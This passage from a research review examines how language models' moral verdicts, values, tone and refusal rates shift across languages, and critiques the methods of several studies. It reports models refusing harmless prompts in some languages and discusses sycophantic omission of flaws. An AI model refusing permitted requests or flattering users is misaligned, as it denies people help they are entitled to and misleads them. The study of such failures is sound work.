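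To test for local values more directly, the researchers checked whether the moral profiles in UniMoral predicted the models' choices. These profiles record how much weight annotators gave to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Care did not predict choices in any language. Fairness did in English and Spanish, but in opposite directions, and authority and purity did in Russian. None of the five predicted choices in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. In total, the researchers found four links in 30 tests (five concerns in each of six languages), and chance alone would produce one or two.

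This agrees with the questionnaires, where changing the language changed models' answers but didn't bring them much closer to local opinion. For Hindi and Arabic, though, the evidence is weaker than it looks. If half of a model's answers in a language are wrong for technical reasons, no human value will predict them well, whatever the model has learned about its speakers.

Farid and colleagues found that the models' decisions were more strongly linked to the wording of the stories than to the annotators' values. Across 264,897 decisions on translated stories, words about care made a model more likely to permit the act in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, but not in Hindi or Spanish. English, Russian and Chinese had the same pattern for all five concerns, which would be odd if the models had absorbed three separate cultures. The word lists are a weak point because the researchers translated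 them from English. When they translated the lists back, the Arabic one matched the original least well.

### Tracing a model's answers to its training text

Unlike most developers, the Allen Institute for AI published the text it used to train its model OLMo-2. It also released OLMoTrace, a tool that searches this text for word sequences that reappear in the model's answers. Farid and colleagues used OLMoTrace on about 33,000 of OLMo-2's answers to moral dilemmas, most of them in English.

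About 3 per cent of the tokens in the English answers were part of a verbatim match with the training text. On UniMoral the figure ranged from 1.8 per cent in Hindi to 3.9 per cent in Russian. Right and wrong answers overlapped with the training text equally, so there is no sign that OLMo-2 gets dilemmas right by reproducing memorised text. The exact percentages are less informative, because the search capped the density of matches, which limits how much matching text the tool keeps. The researchers also report that only about 1 per cent of the matched text was in the verdict, but a small share is expected because the verdict is a single digit.

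One large web crawl supplied more than 90 per cent of the documents matched to English answers, about half of those matched to Chinese answers, and 18 per cent of those matched to Russian answers. A collection of computer code also supplied many of the documents matched to Chinese answers. About 97 per cent of the web pages matched to English answers were in English, and 89 per cent of those matched to Chinese answers were in Chinese.

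This is weak evidence that OLMo-2 draws on Russian culture when it answers in Russian, because the search looked for identical wording, and a Russian sentence can only match text that contains the same Russian words. Suppose the model learned from English text that parents should stay out of their adult children's marriages, and then applied that rule in a Russian answer. The search would return Russian pages with similar phrases and miss all the English pages the model learned the rule from. It would also miss Russian pages that made the same point in different words. The problem is greater for OLMo-2 because most of its training text was English.

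A match can also be irrelevant. The pages most often matched to English answers include a management textbook's chapter on ethical decisions and an online debate about utilitarianism, which at least concern morality. The pages most often matched to Chinese answers include sites that sell essays to students, commentary on the video-game industry and an article about a restaurant's design. These probably share only stock phrases with the model's answers.

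Farid and colleagues accept that a match does not show that a document caused a judgment. To show causation, researchers would have to remove or add text, retrain the model and see whether its verdicts changed.

### Separating the language of the story from the language of the reasoning

In Farid and colleagues' experiments, a model that read a story in Hindi also had to reason in Hindi, so either the reading or the reasoning could have changed the verdict. Li and colleagues separated the two for English and Chinese. They took 847 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and adapted another 1,048 from CMoralEval into the same form. Nine models judged every story under four conditions. The table shows these conditions with invented percentages of stories in which a model condemns the narrator.

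| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Story in English | 45 | 38 |
| Story in Chinese | 47 | 36 |

An ordinary test compares only the top left with the bottom right. It would find a drop of nine points and could not say where it came from. Li and colleagues measure each factor while holding the other constant. If Y(*s*, *r*) is the percentage condemned with the story in language *s* and the reasoning in language *r*, and E and C stand for English and Chinese, then:

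input effect = ½ × ( |Y(C,E) − Y(E,E)| + |Y(C,C) − Y(E,C)| )

reasoning effect = ½ × ( |Y(E,C) − Y(E,E)| + |Y(C,C) − Y(C,E)| )

With the invented figures, the input effect is ½ × (|47 − 45| + |36 − 38|) = 2 points, and the reasoning effect is ½ × (|38 − 45| + |36 − 47|) = 9 points. Both formulas use absolute values, so they ignore the direction of each change. Putting the story into Chinese raised the rate by two points in one column and lowered it by two in the other, so its net effect was zero. Reasoning in Chinese lowered the rate in both rows.

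Li and colleagues report an average reasoning effect of 7.2 points and an average input effect of 3.5 points on the Reddit stories, and 6.9 and 3.3 on the Chinese ones. Applying these formulas to the verdict rates they print for each model gives different averages, about 11.3 and 7.2 for the Reddit stories and 6.2 and 2.0 for the Chinese ones. The reasoning language still has the larger effect on both sets, but the reported ratio of about two to one is uncertain.

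The effects also depend heavily on the model. The reasoning effect was over 20 points for Ernie, from the Chinese company Baidu, while both effects were under three points for Claude Sonnet 4. Some models did not always reason in the language they were told to use. When Ernie was given a Chinese story and told to reason in English, it did so for 37 per cent of the Reddit stories and none of the others. Among the six models that nearly always followed the instruction, the reasoning effect was 5.2 points and the input effect was 3.5.

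#### More lenient in Chinese

On the Reddit stories, changing only the language of the story flipped about 18 per cent of verdicts on average, and so did changing only the language of the reasoning. Flips caused by the story's language went both ways and largely cancelled out, but reasoning in Chinese made models more lenient overall. When the reasoning switched from English to Chinese, 68 per cent of the flips went from condemning the narrator to clearing them.

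The models were more lenient than Reddit users, condemning 39.6 per cent of the narrators on average, compared with 53.6 per cent. Moving both the story and the reasoning from English to Chinese lowered their condemnation rate by about another 5.6 percentage points across 13 models, although GLM, Claude, Gemini and o4-mini became slightly or moderately harsher on the Reddit stories.

Li and colleagues argue that models became more forgiving in Chinese without changing their priorities. They had five models rate how strongly each story involved concerns such as harm, loyalty and authority, then calculated how much each concern pushed a model towards condemning the narrator. The order of these concerns barely changed between languages (average rank correlation 0.88). The biggest change was in a model's baseline readiness to condemn anyone. This counts against the idea that models switch to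 another moral outlook, because a model with different values in Chinese should have reordered its concerns.

Individual explanations sometimes suggest otherwise. In one story, a couple staying with relatives showered together, and the narrator asked them to stop. In English, a model judged the narrator wrong for imposing a pointless rule on guests under great stress. In Chinese, it judged the narrator right, explaining that homeowners may set basic rules and that shared bathing can be awkward in Chinese families. Nothing in the English original says that the family is Chinese.

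The instruction itself may have encouraged this. To make a model reason in Chinese, the researchers told it that it was a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese, which a model might reasonably treat as a role to play. On 30 stories, they instead told three models to answer in Chinese but keep the moral standards they would use in English. The share of verdicts that flipped from the English ones fell from 50 to 37 per cent for Ernie, from 29 to 25 for Qwen and from 11.5 to 7.7 for Claude. The drops for Qwen and Claude each amount to about one story. The role probably accounts for some of the effect, but the test is far too small to show how much.

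#### Checks on the translations

The translations sometimes moved a story to China, so the team had two bilingual readers check a sample. They also compared the five models' ratings of the moral concerns in each story between the English and Chinese versions. The ratings correlated at 0.89 for the Reddit stories and about 0.83 for the Chinese set. Li and colleagues also repeated the full design for eight models with Google Translate, which translates more literally. The reasoning effect was 7.8 points and the input effect 3.4, so the main result does not depend on one translator.

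The overall shift towards leniency was less robust. With Google's translations, the drop from all-English to all-Chinese was 2.6 points instead of 5.6. That difference could be chance, or a looser, more colloquial translation could account for about half of the original shift.

The design controls the language in which a model writes out its reasoning but not its internal computation, which may differ from what it writes. Even when the English and Chinese explanations for a story were most alike, about 3 per cent of verdicts still flipped, so the written reasoning does not fully determine the verdict. The leniency might also come from the shorter reasoning in Chinese, in which case limiting the length of the English reasoning could produce the same shift.

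### Trolley problems in 107 languages

Li and colleagues covered one pair of languages, both with plenty of training text. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) instead used very simple dilemmas in 107 languages. In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes fail, and it must kill one of two people or groups, such as a boy or an elderly man. The scenarios come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that gathered about 40 million human decisions.

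They used Google Translate to put 460 scenarios into every language, presented each in both orders, and tested 19 models. For each language they recorded six percentages: how often a model spared humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the unfit, and people of high status over people of low status. They then calculated the distance between these preferences and people's:

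misalignment = √( sum over the six preferences of (model's rate − people's rate)² )

The misalignment score, where lower is better, runs from 0 to √6 (about 2.45) when rates are written as fractions. Models' preferences varied with the language, with a standard deviation between 15 and 25 points depending on the model. But for most models, misalignment had almost no correlation with how many people speak the language. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.58 in English, 0.51 in Hindi, 0.38 in Chinese and 0.37 in Luxembourgish.

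Jin and colleagues take this as evidence against a disadvantage for low-resource languages, but the number of speakers is a poor measure of how much text a language has. Bengali has many times more speakers than Dutch but much less text on the web. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the language mix.

The misalignment score would also fail to detect that a model doesn't understand a language. Suppose people spare the young in 75 per cent of cases. A model that picks at random (50 per cent) and one that always spares the young (100 per cent) are both 25 points from the human figure. GPT-4o mini was rated the most misaligned model largely because it was so decisive. For example, it always saved humans over pets. Confusion in a language would push a model's choices closer to random, which could even improve its score.

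Some of the differences between languages are hard to interpret. Llama 3.1 70B always chose to save humans over pets in most languages, but did so less reliably in a group that includes Georgian, Filipino and Maltese. The model may give animals more weight in those languages, or it may have misinterpreted some of the scenarios, which would also pull its choices towards 50 per cent.

### Testing whether the problem is comprehension

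Models may do worse in Hindi and Arabic because they understand those languages less well, not because of their values, and the same could be said of most results in this field. This explanation is plausible for small models and languages with little training text. It doesn't explain the leniency in Chinese well, because DeepSeek, Qwen and Ernie, all from Chinese developers, became much more lenient in Chinese on the Reddit stories. In Hindi, the gap between a score of 0.93 on one part of ETHICS and 0.13 on another shows that comprehension cannot be the only problem, but it doesn't show that values are part of the problem.

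#### Questions about the facts

The most direct way to test whether comprehension explains the difference in verdicts is to ask the model about the facts of each story in the language the story was told in. For the paternity-test story, a researcher could ask how long the couple had been together and who demanded the test. The researcher would then compare verdicts only on the stories that the model understood in both languages. If the difference disappears, comprehension was the cause. Farid et al. and Li et al. both checked that their translations preserved the meaning, but a model can still misread an accurate translation.

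The questions need to cover what the verdict depends on. A model may correctly identify that the girlfriend is pregnant but not that the parents' offer of help was conditional, which some languages may express with a single suffix.

#### Repeat runs as a noise floor

A model's verdicts on the same story can vary widely within one language. If a model returns a verdict against the narrator with probability *p* on each reading, the verdicts from two readings differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). A model that gives the same verdict nine times out of ten therefore gives different verdicts in 18 per cent of pairs of readings.

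Li and colleagues found the same average flip rate when they changed only the language of the Reddit stories. They ran each condition once, with the model always picking the most likely next token. Repeating a run at that setting would mostly return the same answer and wouldn't reveal how close the decision was.

Rewording the story in the same language gives a fairer baseline, because a translation changes the wording too. Jin and colleagues did this for two Llama 3 models in 14 languages, and two versions of the same dilemma received different answers 19 per cent of the time. Their models and dilemmas differ from Li and colleagues', so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, Li and colleagues' flip rate of 18 per cent is not obviously higher than rewording alone would cause.

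Flip rates are also fairly insensitive to real differences between languages. Suppose a model condemns a narrator in 60 per cent of runs in English and 40 per cent in Chinese. Two runs in different languages then disagree 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while two runs in the same language disagree 48 per cent of the time. The 20-point shift adds only four points to the flip rate. Comparing condemnation rates between languages over many runs shows the shift much more clearly.

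#### Shifts in a consistent direction

Random misreadings should change verdicts in both directions, while different values should shift them in one direction, and more on some topics than on others. Reasoning in Chinese shifted verdicts in one direction, which meets the first of these two conditions for a difference in values. Presenting the story in Chinese mostly did not, since the changes cancelled out across models, although a single model might still lean in one direction.

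A consistent direction does not prove a difference in values, however. A model that is confused or has reasoned only briefly may give a default answer such as "not wrong", and if it does so more often in one language, it will look more lenient there. Researchers could detect a habit of answering yes or no by asking in half of the runs whether the narrator was right, and in the other half whether the narrator was wrong. To detect a habit of siding with whoever tells the story, they would also have to retell some of the stories from the other person's point of view.

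A model's wrong answers on a benchmark like UniMoral could also be informative. If people in several languages judged the same dilemmas, a researcher could check whether a model that understood the Hindi version of a dilemma but disagreed with Hindi speakers agreed with English speakers instead. If this was usually the case, its Hindi answers would reflect English speakers' values. If its errors matched neither group's judgments more often than chance, confusion or a faulty answer format would better explain them.

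## Records of real conversations and audits of refusals

Questionnaires and dilemmas show how a model answers questions that researchers wrote, but users more often want help with a job decision, a family quarrel or a business idea. Few ask the same question in two languages, so they rarely find out that the answer might have been kinder or stricter in the other. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) looks at such differences in the company's records of real use.

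### Warmth and rigour in 20 languages

The researchers sampled 309,815 conversations about subjective tasks with no single right answer on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The conversations took place over two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. They sampled equally from three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on the service, with roughly 5,000 conversations per model in each language.

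Sonnet 4.6 marked each of 339 values as present or absent in every conversation. The researchers made this list by hand, merging the 3,307 values that *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Anthropic study, had catalogued in the answers of older Claude models. A value here is any consideration that an answer displays, such as encouragement, accuracy or brevity, so the study covers tone and working style as well as morals.

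People who write in different languages may also ask for different things, so the researchers had Claude label the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed, and adjusted for all three. They then looked for labels that tend to occur together. Warm answers, for example, are often also encouraging and less often rigorous. This gave four axes, and a conversation's place on each is roughly:

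position = sum over the 339 values of (the value's weight on the axis × how much more or less it appeared than the task, topic and user's values would predict)

| Axis | Values with the most weight | Languages at the two ends |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth or rigour | Positive framing, encouragement; accuracy, transparency | Warmth in Hindi and Arabic, rigour in English and Russian |
| Deference or caution | Accommodation, adaptability; responsible guidance, harm reduction | Deference in Arabic, caution in English |
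| Depth or brevity | Nuance, critical thinking; brevity, compliance | Depth in English, brevity in Arabic |
| Candour or execution | Honesty, humility; results, optimisation | Candour in Dutch, execution in Indonesian |

Languages differed most on warmth and candour. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more polite language and humour and more often praised the user's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence.

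The four axes capture 15 per cent of the variation in the 339 labels that remains after the adjustments. That figure includes variation from any cause, so language could explain far less than 15 per cent.

Anthropic says that values vary "meaningfully" with language, but in its text it ranks the languages without giving the size of the differences. For a sense of scale, Sonnet 4.6 was on average 0.14 standard deviations towards deference, Opus 4.6 was 0.09 towards deference, and Opus 4.7 was 0.24 towards caution. These differences account for about 3 per cent of the variation along the axis, since (0.14² + 0.09² + 0.24²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.028. Anthropic calls the differences between models small relative to the variation between conversations.

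A shift towards warmth also doesn't necessarily mean a loss of accuracy. Each position is a balance between two groups of labels, so a Hindi answer that makes all the same corrections as an English one but adds a compliment still moves towards warmth.

### What the controls can and cannot remove

The controls address the most obvious objection, which is that the differences between languages come from the users rather than from Claude. If people writing in Hindi asked for comfort more often than people writing in Russian, Claude's answers would be warmer in Hindi even if it treated every request alike. Adjusting for the task should remove that difference, and adjusting for the user's values should remove any difference that arises because the users themselves are warmer.

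But the controls only adjust for differences that the labels record. Two requests for feedback on a business plan count as the same task, even if one comes from a student and the other from an accountant, or one plan is better. Anthropic lists age, profession and region as possible influences that it has yet to study. Users also partly choose which language they write in. Many people in India could write to Claude in either Hindi or English, and those who choose Hindi may differ in age or schooling from those who choose English.

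Adjusting for the user's friendliness could also hide part of a difference that Claude's own answers produced. Users react to Claude's tone, so a friendly first answer may make them friendlier.

The labels are a more serious problem, because a Claude model assigned them and may apply them differently across languages. Ordinary politeness in Hindi can sound effusive in English, and if Sonnet 4.6 counts it as warmth, it will label a neutral Hindi answer as warm. The Decoder reports that Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule out some remaining bias. Translation is a good check that the labeller treats the same content alike, but a weaker check on politeness, because a translated conversation may keep the tone of the original and lack the courtesies Claude would have used if it had written in Hindi originally.

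In the earlier study by Huang and colleagues, human reviewers judged 98.8 per cent of the values that Claude had extracted to be accurate. Even with overall accuracy that high, Claude's labels could still be biased in one language. Bilingual readers could check for this by labelling a sample of Hindi and Russian answers without seeing Claude's labels.

Anthropic has not identified the cause of the differences and does not discuss the tokenizer. It suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with abundant data. The kind of text could also matter, if professional writing makes up more of the data in some languages than in others. Claude may also be following each language's conversational norms. The results fit all of these explanations, since Hindi and Arabic have much less text on the web than English and Russian but also have different conventions of politeness.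 Anthropic could test the explanations because it has the training data, which outside researchers lack.

### The same requests in six languages

Sending identical requests in several languages removes the differences between users. Baluta (2026), who spent 12 years assessing language proficiency at a US government language school, did this with Sonnet 4.6 in *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*. Baluta used 12 prompts in English, French, German, Italian, Romanian and Spanish, and collected three answers to each prompt in each language, for a total of 216.

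French answers averaged 266 words, English ones 213 and German ones 205. Baluta suggests that French speakers may be getting more information, but word counts can't show that, because languages can use different numbers of words for the same thing. For example, one German answer used the single word *Gradientenabstieg* for what English calls "gradient descent" and French calls *descente de gradient*.

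In one deliberately vague prompt, the user has heard that it would be better not to come and asks what to do, without saying who said so or what the occasion is. In German, Claude asked for details in all three runs before offering any advice, while in Italian and Romanian it gave advice more or less immediately. Baluta describes the Spanish answers inconsistently, writing in one place that Claude settled on an interpretation without saying so and in another that it set out several and asked for more context.

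Baluta interprets these differences as national styles of conversation, but three answers per language are thin evidence for that. The main analysis used only the first answer, generated at a setting that makes answers vary from run to run. Claude explained neural networks through darts in German and wine tasting in Romanian, but a few more runs might have produced the wine example in German and the darts example in Romanian.

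The omissions Baluta found are more informative. When asked in Romanian how to honour an elderly relative who had died, Claude never mentioned the *parastas* (an Orthodox memorial service), *pomană* (food or alms given in the dead person's name) or *coliva* (a sweet dish of boiled wheat). The advice read like a translation of a general English answer. Yet in a creative writing task, it compared umbrellas in the rain to mushrooms, which Baluta considers a distinctly Romanian image. Claude could therefore write fluent, even idiomatic Romanian without drawing on Romanian customs in its advice.

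When another prompt asked for emotional support, Claude recommended professional help in all six languages but gave a crisis line number only in German. Baluta connects this to German trust in institutions. That is a poor reason for leaving the number out elsewhere, since Italy has crisis lines too. Uncertainty about the user's country doesn't explain the difference either, because most Italian speakers live in Italy, while German speakers may well live in Austria or Switzerland, where the German number is of little use.

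### Too many refusals and too few

When a request touches on violence, religion or race, a model can fail by helping with something harmful or by turning away a harmless question. The overall refusal rate does not distinguish these failures, as some invented percentages show:

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | All requests refused, if half are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90 | 5 | 47.5 |
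| Language A | 75 | 1 | 38 |
| Language B | 50 | 40 | 45 |

In language A, the model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests about as well as in English but refuses both less often. Safety training mostly in English could have this effect. In language B, its overall refusal rate is almost the same as in English, but it refuses harmful and harmless requests at similar rates, so it probably doesn't understand what users are asking.

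#### Twelve South Asian languages

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models with 500 prompts that native speakers had translated into 12 South Asian languages. The prompts covered subjects such as caste, religion, health and politics, and 125 were harmless, like a question about the capital of Kerala. GPT-4o classified each of the 60,000 answers as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous.

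Mistral-7B, a small, older model, refused 61.6 per cent of the harmless prompts in Punjabi, 30.4 per cent in Bengali and 24.0 per cent in Odia. Even so, GPT-4o judged 45.5 per cent of Mistral's answers unsafe across all prompts and languages. Refusals did not consistently increase as text became scarcer. Qwen1.5-7B refused 33.6 per cent of harmless prompts in Hindi but only 21.6 per cent in Bengali and 22.4 per cent in Nepali, although Hindi has more text than Nepali. The gaps between models were also much wider than those between languages. GPT-4o rated 83.7 per cent of Grok-3's answers safe and 4.6 per cent of Qwen1.5's.

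Pattnayak and Chowdhuri emphasise that all 12 versions of a prompt received the same label only 12.8 per cent of the time. A single odd label out of 12 counts as disagreement, so this figure can be low even when most labels match. If every answer had an 84 per cent chance of getting the prompt's usual label, whatever the language, all 12 would agree about 12 per cent of the time (0.84¹² ≈ 0.12). The researchers ran each prompt once per language, so they cannot tell how much of the disagreement is ordinary variation. Some of it also comes from GPT-4o, which assigned the labels and agreed only moderately well with human annotators. Its instructions were to label factually incorrect answers unsafe, so a model with poor Odia could be rated unsafe just for getting facts wrong.

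They also checked whether tokenizers might be responsible for the differences. They ran 5,000 of the prompts through the tokenizers of two other multilingual models, IndicBERT and XLM-R, and found no unknown tokens in any language, so they concluded that gaps in script coverage are probably not the cause. But the ten audited models use other tokenizers, and many modern tokenizers fall back on bytes, so they never produce an unknown token even when they split a word into many pieces. The two they tested need only 1.3 to 1.5 tokens per word, far fewer than many models need for these languages. The check therefore doesn't show whether splitting words into many tokens contributes to the differences.

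Fragmentation may have affected the labels, because the researchers limited every answer to 200 tokens. Odia needs nearly ten times as many tokens as English on the tokenizer of Qwen2.5, a later model in the same family as Qwen1.5, so 200 tokens hold roughly one Odia sentence. Qwen1.5's Odia answers had the highest rate of ambiguous labels in the study, 53.8 per cent, and under the guidelines for human annotators, ambiguous answers include incomplete ones. In one example, GPT-4o labelled a Kannada answer ambiguous because it was incomplete and took no clear position. Raising the limit in proportion to the number of tokens each language needs would show how many of these labels the limit caused.

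#### English and Swahili

Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 4,900 unfinished English sentences and their machine translations into Swahili to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each sentence named a group of people, as in "A [group] is known for...". GPT-5.2 refused to complete 169 of the English sentences and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini refused none in either language.

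Of the 169 refusals, 104 were about race or ethnicity. Zhang and colleagues give a refusal rate of 17.8 per cent for "Black person", but this is probably that group's share of all refusals, since 17.8 per cent of 169 is 30, while 17.8 per cent of the group's 50 sentences is not a whole number. If so, GPT-5.2 refused 30 of the 50 English sentences about a Black person, or 60 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues consider the sentences neutral, so they call these false refusals. They think GPT-5.2 reacts to particular English phrases because most safety training is in English. Gemini's results indicate that this depends on the developer's choices and does not follow automatically from the shortage of Swahili text. Swahili makes up 0.01 per cent of a large web corpus, compared with about 43 per cent for English.

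It is debatable whether GPT-5.2 refused too much in English or too little in Swahili. A sentence that begins by saying what members of an ethnic group tend to do is easily completed with a generalisation, and the judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found stereotypes in over 40 per cent of GPT-5.2's completions in both languages. Declining to complete some of these sentences was arguably reasonable. The paper also doesn't explain how the researchers identified refusals, and a search for typical English refusal wording would have missed any refusals in Swahili.

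The refusals may also distort another of the paper's results. GPT-5.2's rate of stereotypes about race and ethnicity rose from 39.2 per cent in English to 51.2 per cent in Swahili. The test statistics imply about 600 sentences on race and ethnicity per language, so the English figure represents about 235 stereotypes. If the judge counted refusals as free of stereotypes, leaving out the 104 English refusals raises the English rate to about 47 per cent (235 of 496) and shrinks the gap from 12 points to about four. Most of the apparent increase in bias could therefore be due to the absence of refusals in Swahili.

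Gemini's stereotyped completions were more neutral in tone in Swahili. The share with a positive tone fell from 28.1 to 13.6 per cent, while the neutral share doubled to 40.1 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Gemini writes less expressively in a language it knows less well. The judge may also have missed subtle emotion in Swahili. On a separate set of posts about stress, it was 90 per cent accurate in English and 82 per cent accurate in Swahili translation. But the same judge found much less change in GPT-5.2's tone, so its errors are unlikely to explain the whole shift.

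### Whether the differences are a fault

Anthropic says it is not sure how much of the variation in Claude's answers between languages is desirable. It gives the example of two users who submit the same business plan, one in Hindi and the other in Russian, and whom Claude's feedback could leave with different ideas of how good the plan is. Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to show, does not specify how those values should vary between languages.

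In *One Model, Many Personalities*, hilaryan (2026), a product manager who works on multilingual software, argues that making answers uniform by imposing English-style rigour on every language would also be a bias, and arguably a worse one. Warmth in Hindi and deference in Arabic may partly reflect how people talk in those languages. But hilaryan also thinks some of the variation is almost certainly an accident of which text developers collected, and that people who live with these languages should help decide which differences to keep.

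Conversational norms best justify differences between answers in different languages when only the manner changes. A Hindi speaker who expects some praise before criticism can discount the praise and reach the same view of a plan as a Russian speaker who got the criticism directly. Making the tone identical might then create a misunderstanding. The norms don't justify a Hindi answer that leaves out a flaw the Russian one mentions, because that is closer to sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear.

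Anthropic's labels cannot settle this because they record whether an answer showed encouragement or accuracy, not which flaws it pointed out. Researchers could submit the same flawed plan in both languages, count the flaws each answer mentions, and ask native speakers what they think of the plan after reading the answers. Anthropic has made a related proposal to ask users about their trust in Claude and the quality of their decisions.

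Conversational norms do much less to justify refusals, since no custom of polite Punjabi requires refusing a harmless question. Consistency across languages is also not always the right goal. A Romanian family planning a memorial would have been better served by an answer that differed more from the English one.

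## How values, emotions and harm are represented inside models

A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. The reply looks the same in both cases, so researchers tell them apart by recording what the model computes as it processes text. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token, which the next layer takes as input. In Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, each of the 16 layers produces 2,048 numbers per token.

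### From pieces of words to shared concepts and back

Most researchers describe how models process a non-English sentence in three stages. Suppose a tokenizer splits a Telugu question into many short pieces. The early layers probably combine these pieces into words, since two or three letters mean little by themselves, and activations at this stage differ sharply between languages. In the middle layers, activations depend more on what the sentence is about, so those for the Telugu question and its English translation are more similar. The late layers turn the result into tokens of the output language.

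Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, observed this pattern in Llama 3 8B with 1,000 sentences in each of five languages. The model's representations of the sentences were grouped by language in the first layers, moved closer together towards the middle layers and separated again in the last ones. Japanese and Korean did not fully merge with the other languages even in the middle layers.

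Splitting words into tiny pieces would impair processing in the early layers, and every later layer would then receive a poor representation of the sentence. Too little training text would have the same effect, so a problem found in the early layers would not show whether the tokenizer or the language mix caused it.

### Whether the shared middle is closer to English

Researchers disagree about whether the middle layers are neutral between languages. In 2024, Wendler and colleagues applied Llama 2's last step, which converts activations into words, to its middle layers. When the correct next word was in another language, the middle layers often initially gave a higher probability to its English equivalent.

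The model may translate the text into English, process it in English and translate the result back. Or it may use concepts that belong to no language but lie closest to English words, because English dominated its training. *LinguaMap* (2026) cites Wendler's work as evidence of reasoning in English, while Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, cite it for the view that the middle layers are organised around concepts.

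The method itself may favour English because it can only return tokens in the vocabulary. If "flower" is one token in English and its Telugu equivalent is six, no single token can represent the Telugu word, even if the concept is language-neutral. Some of the apparent preference for English could therefore come from the tokenizer.

English is also not always the favoured language. Martins and Dunn report that Zhao and colleagues (2024) found Chinese to be the main language in the middle layers of a Chinese version of Llama, whatever the input language. In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026), researchers played English recordings to a model and read out words from its middle layers. Of the top words, 52.6 per cent were English and 38.5 per cent Chinese, and the idea of music appeared in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian at once. Translation into English would not explain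 why English speech produced Chinese words. Shared concepts that lie nearest the main training languages explain these results better.

Martins and Dunn doubt that the middle layers are language-neutral. They ran sentences from the European Parliament through Llama 3.2 1B in Portuguese, Spanish and French, and computed an average activation for each language. In the first, middle and last layers, 98 or 99 per cent of sentences were closest to the average for their own language. A simple classifier could also tell about 200 languages apart at every layer, with an average F1 score of 0.91 in the first layer and 0.88 in the middle.

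These results show that a sentence's language remains detectable throughout the model. They are weaker support for Martins and Dunn's claim that the activations are organised mainly by language. Averaging the activations for many thousands of Spanish sentences cancels out their content and leaves what is typical of Spanish, so even a faint trace of Spanish could place a sentence nearest that average. A stricter test would be whether a sentence is closer to its own translation or to an unrelated sentence in the same language. Martins and Dunn accept that shared concepts may exist alongside the information about language. If so, the information about language could affect a verdict at any layer.

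### Directions and cosine similarity

To find how a model represents harm, researchers collect harmful and harmless texts, average the activations for each group at one layer, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The difference is a direction, and a text's position along it serves as a harmfulness score. Here is an invented example with two numbers per activation instead of thousands:

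| | English | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Average for harmful texts | (5, 6) | (4, 3.5) |
| Average for harmless texts | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Direction (difference) | (3, 4) | (2, 1.5) |
| Length of the difference | 5 | 2.5 |
| Average score of harmful texts on the English direction | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| Average score of harmless texts on the English direction | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The score of a text with activation (*x*, *y*) on the English direction is (3*x* + 4*y*) ÷ 5. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree:

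cosine = (sum of the products of matching numbers) ÷ (length of the first × length of the second)

The cosine here is (3 × 2 + 4 × 1.5) ÷ (5 × 2.5) = 0.96. A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite. Cosine does not depend on length. Harmful and harmless texts are half as far apart in language B as in English, but the cosine would still be 0.96 if they were a hundredth as far apart.

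### Value concepts in 16 languages

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, applied this method to seven concepts: everyday morality, duty, utilitarianism, fairness, truthfulness, toxicity and harmfulness. They translated English datasets into 15 other languages with Google Translate and extracted a separate direction for each concept in each language. The models are old, but the study is useful because its three model families were trained on very different language mixes.

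They first tested whether the concepts were present. The direction had to score two new texts, such as a harmless instruction and a harmful one, in the right order, which would happen half the time by chance. The smallest model, BLOOMZ-560M, was least accurate in Chichewa, at about 65 per cent. Chichewa made up 0.00007 per cent of its training text. The largest BLOOMZ model exceeded 81 per cent in ten of the 12 languages in its training data. The models therefore had some representation of these concepts even in languages that were very rare in their training text.

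How similar the directions were, and whether a direction from one language worked in another, depended on the model family:

| Models | Training text | Similarity of directions | Transfer between languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | About 90% English | English differs from the rest, which are more alike | Mostly from English to others |
| Qwen | Only Chinese and English named by the developer | Chinese and English differ from the rest | Mostly from Chinese and English to others |
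| BLOOMZ | 30% English, the rest more evenly spread | High among languages with more text, low for Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa | Both ways, except for the smallest languages |

In Llama 2, the English direction stood out from those of the other 15 languages, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model translates everything into English. If it did, the English direction should have closely resembled the others. Machine translation could have given the text in the other languages shared quirks that the original English lacked, but BLOOMZ processed the same translations and its English direction did not stand out.

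Related languages also had similar directions. In BLOOMZ, the directions for Tamil and Telugu differed from those for most languages but closely resembled each other, as did those for Swahili and Chichewa. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, similarity between directions barely correlated with family relationship across all pairs of languages (−0.04). When Xu and colleagues compared only pairs with similar amounts of training text, the correlation rose to 0.77. Comparisons of languages inside models are therefore also subject to Galton's problem, because related languages can't be counted as independent cases.

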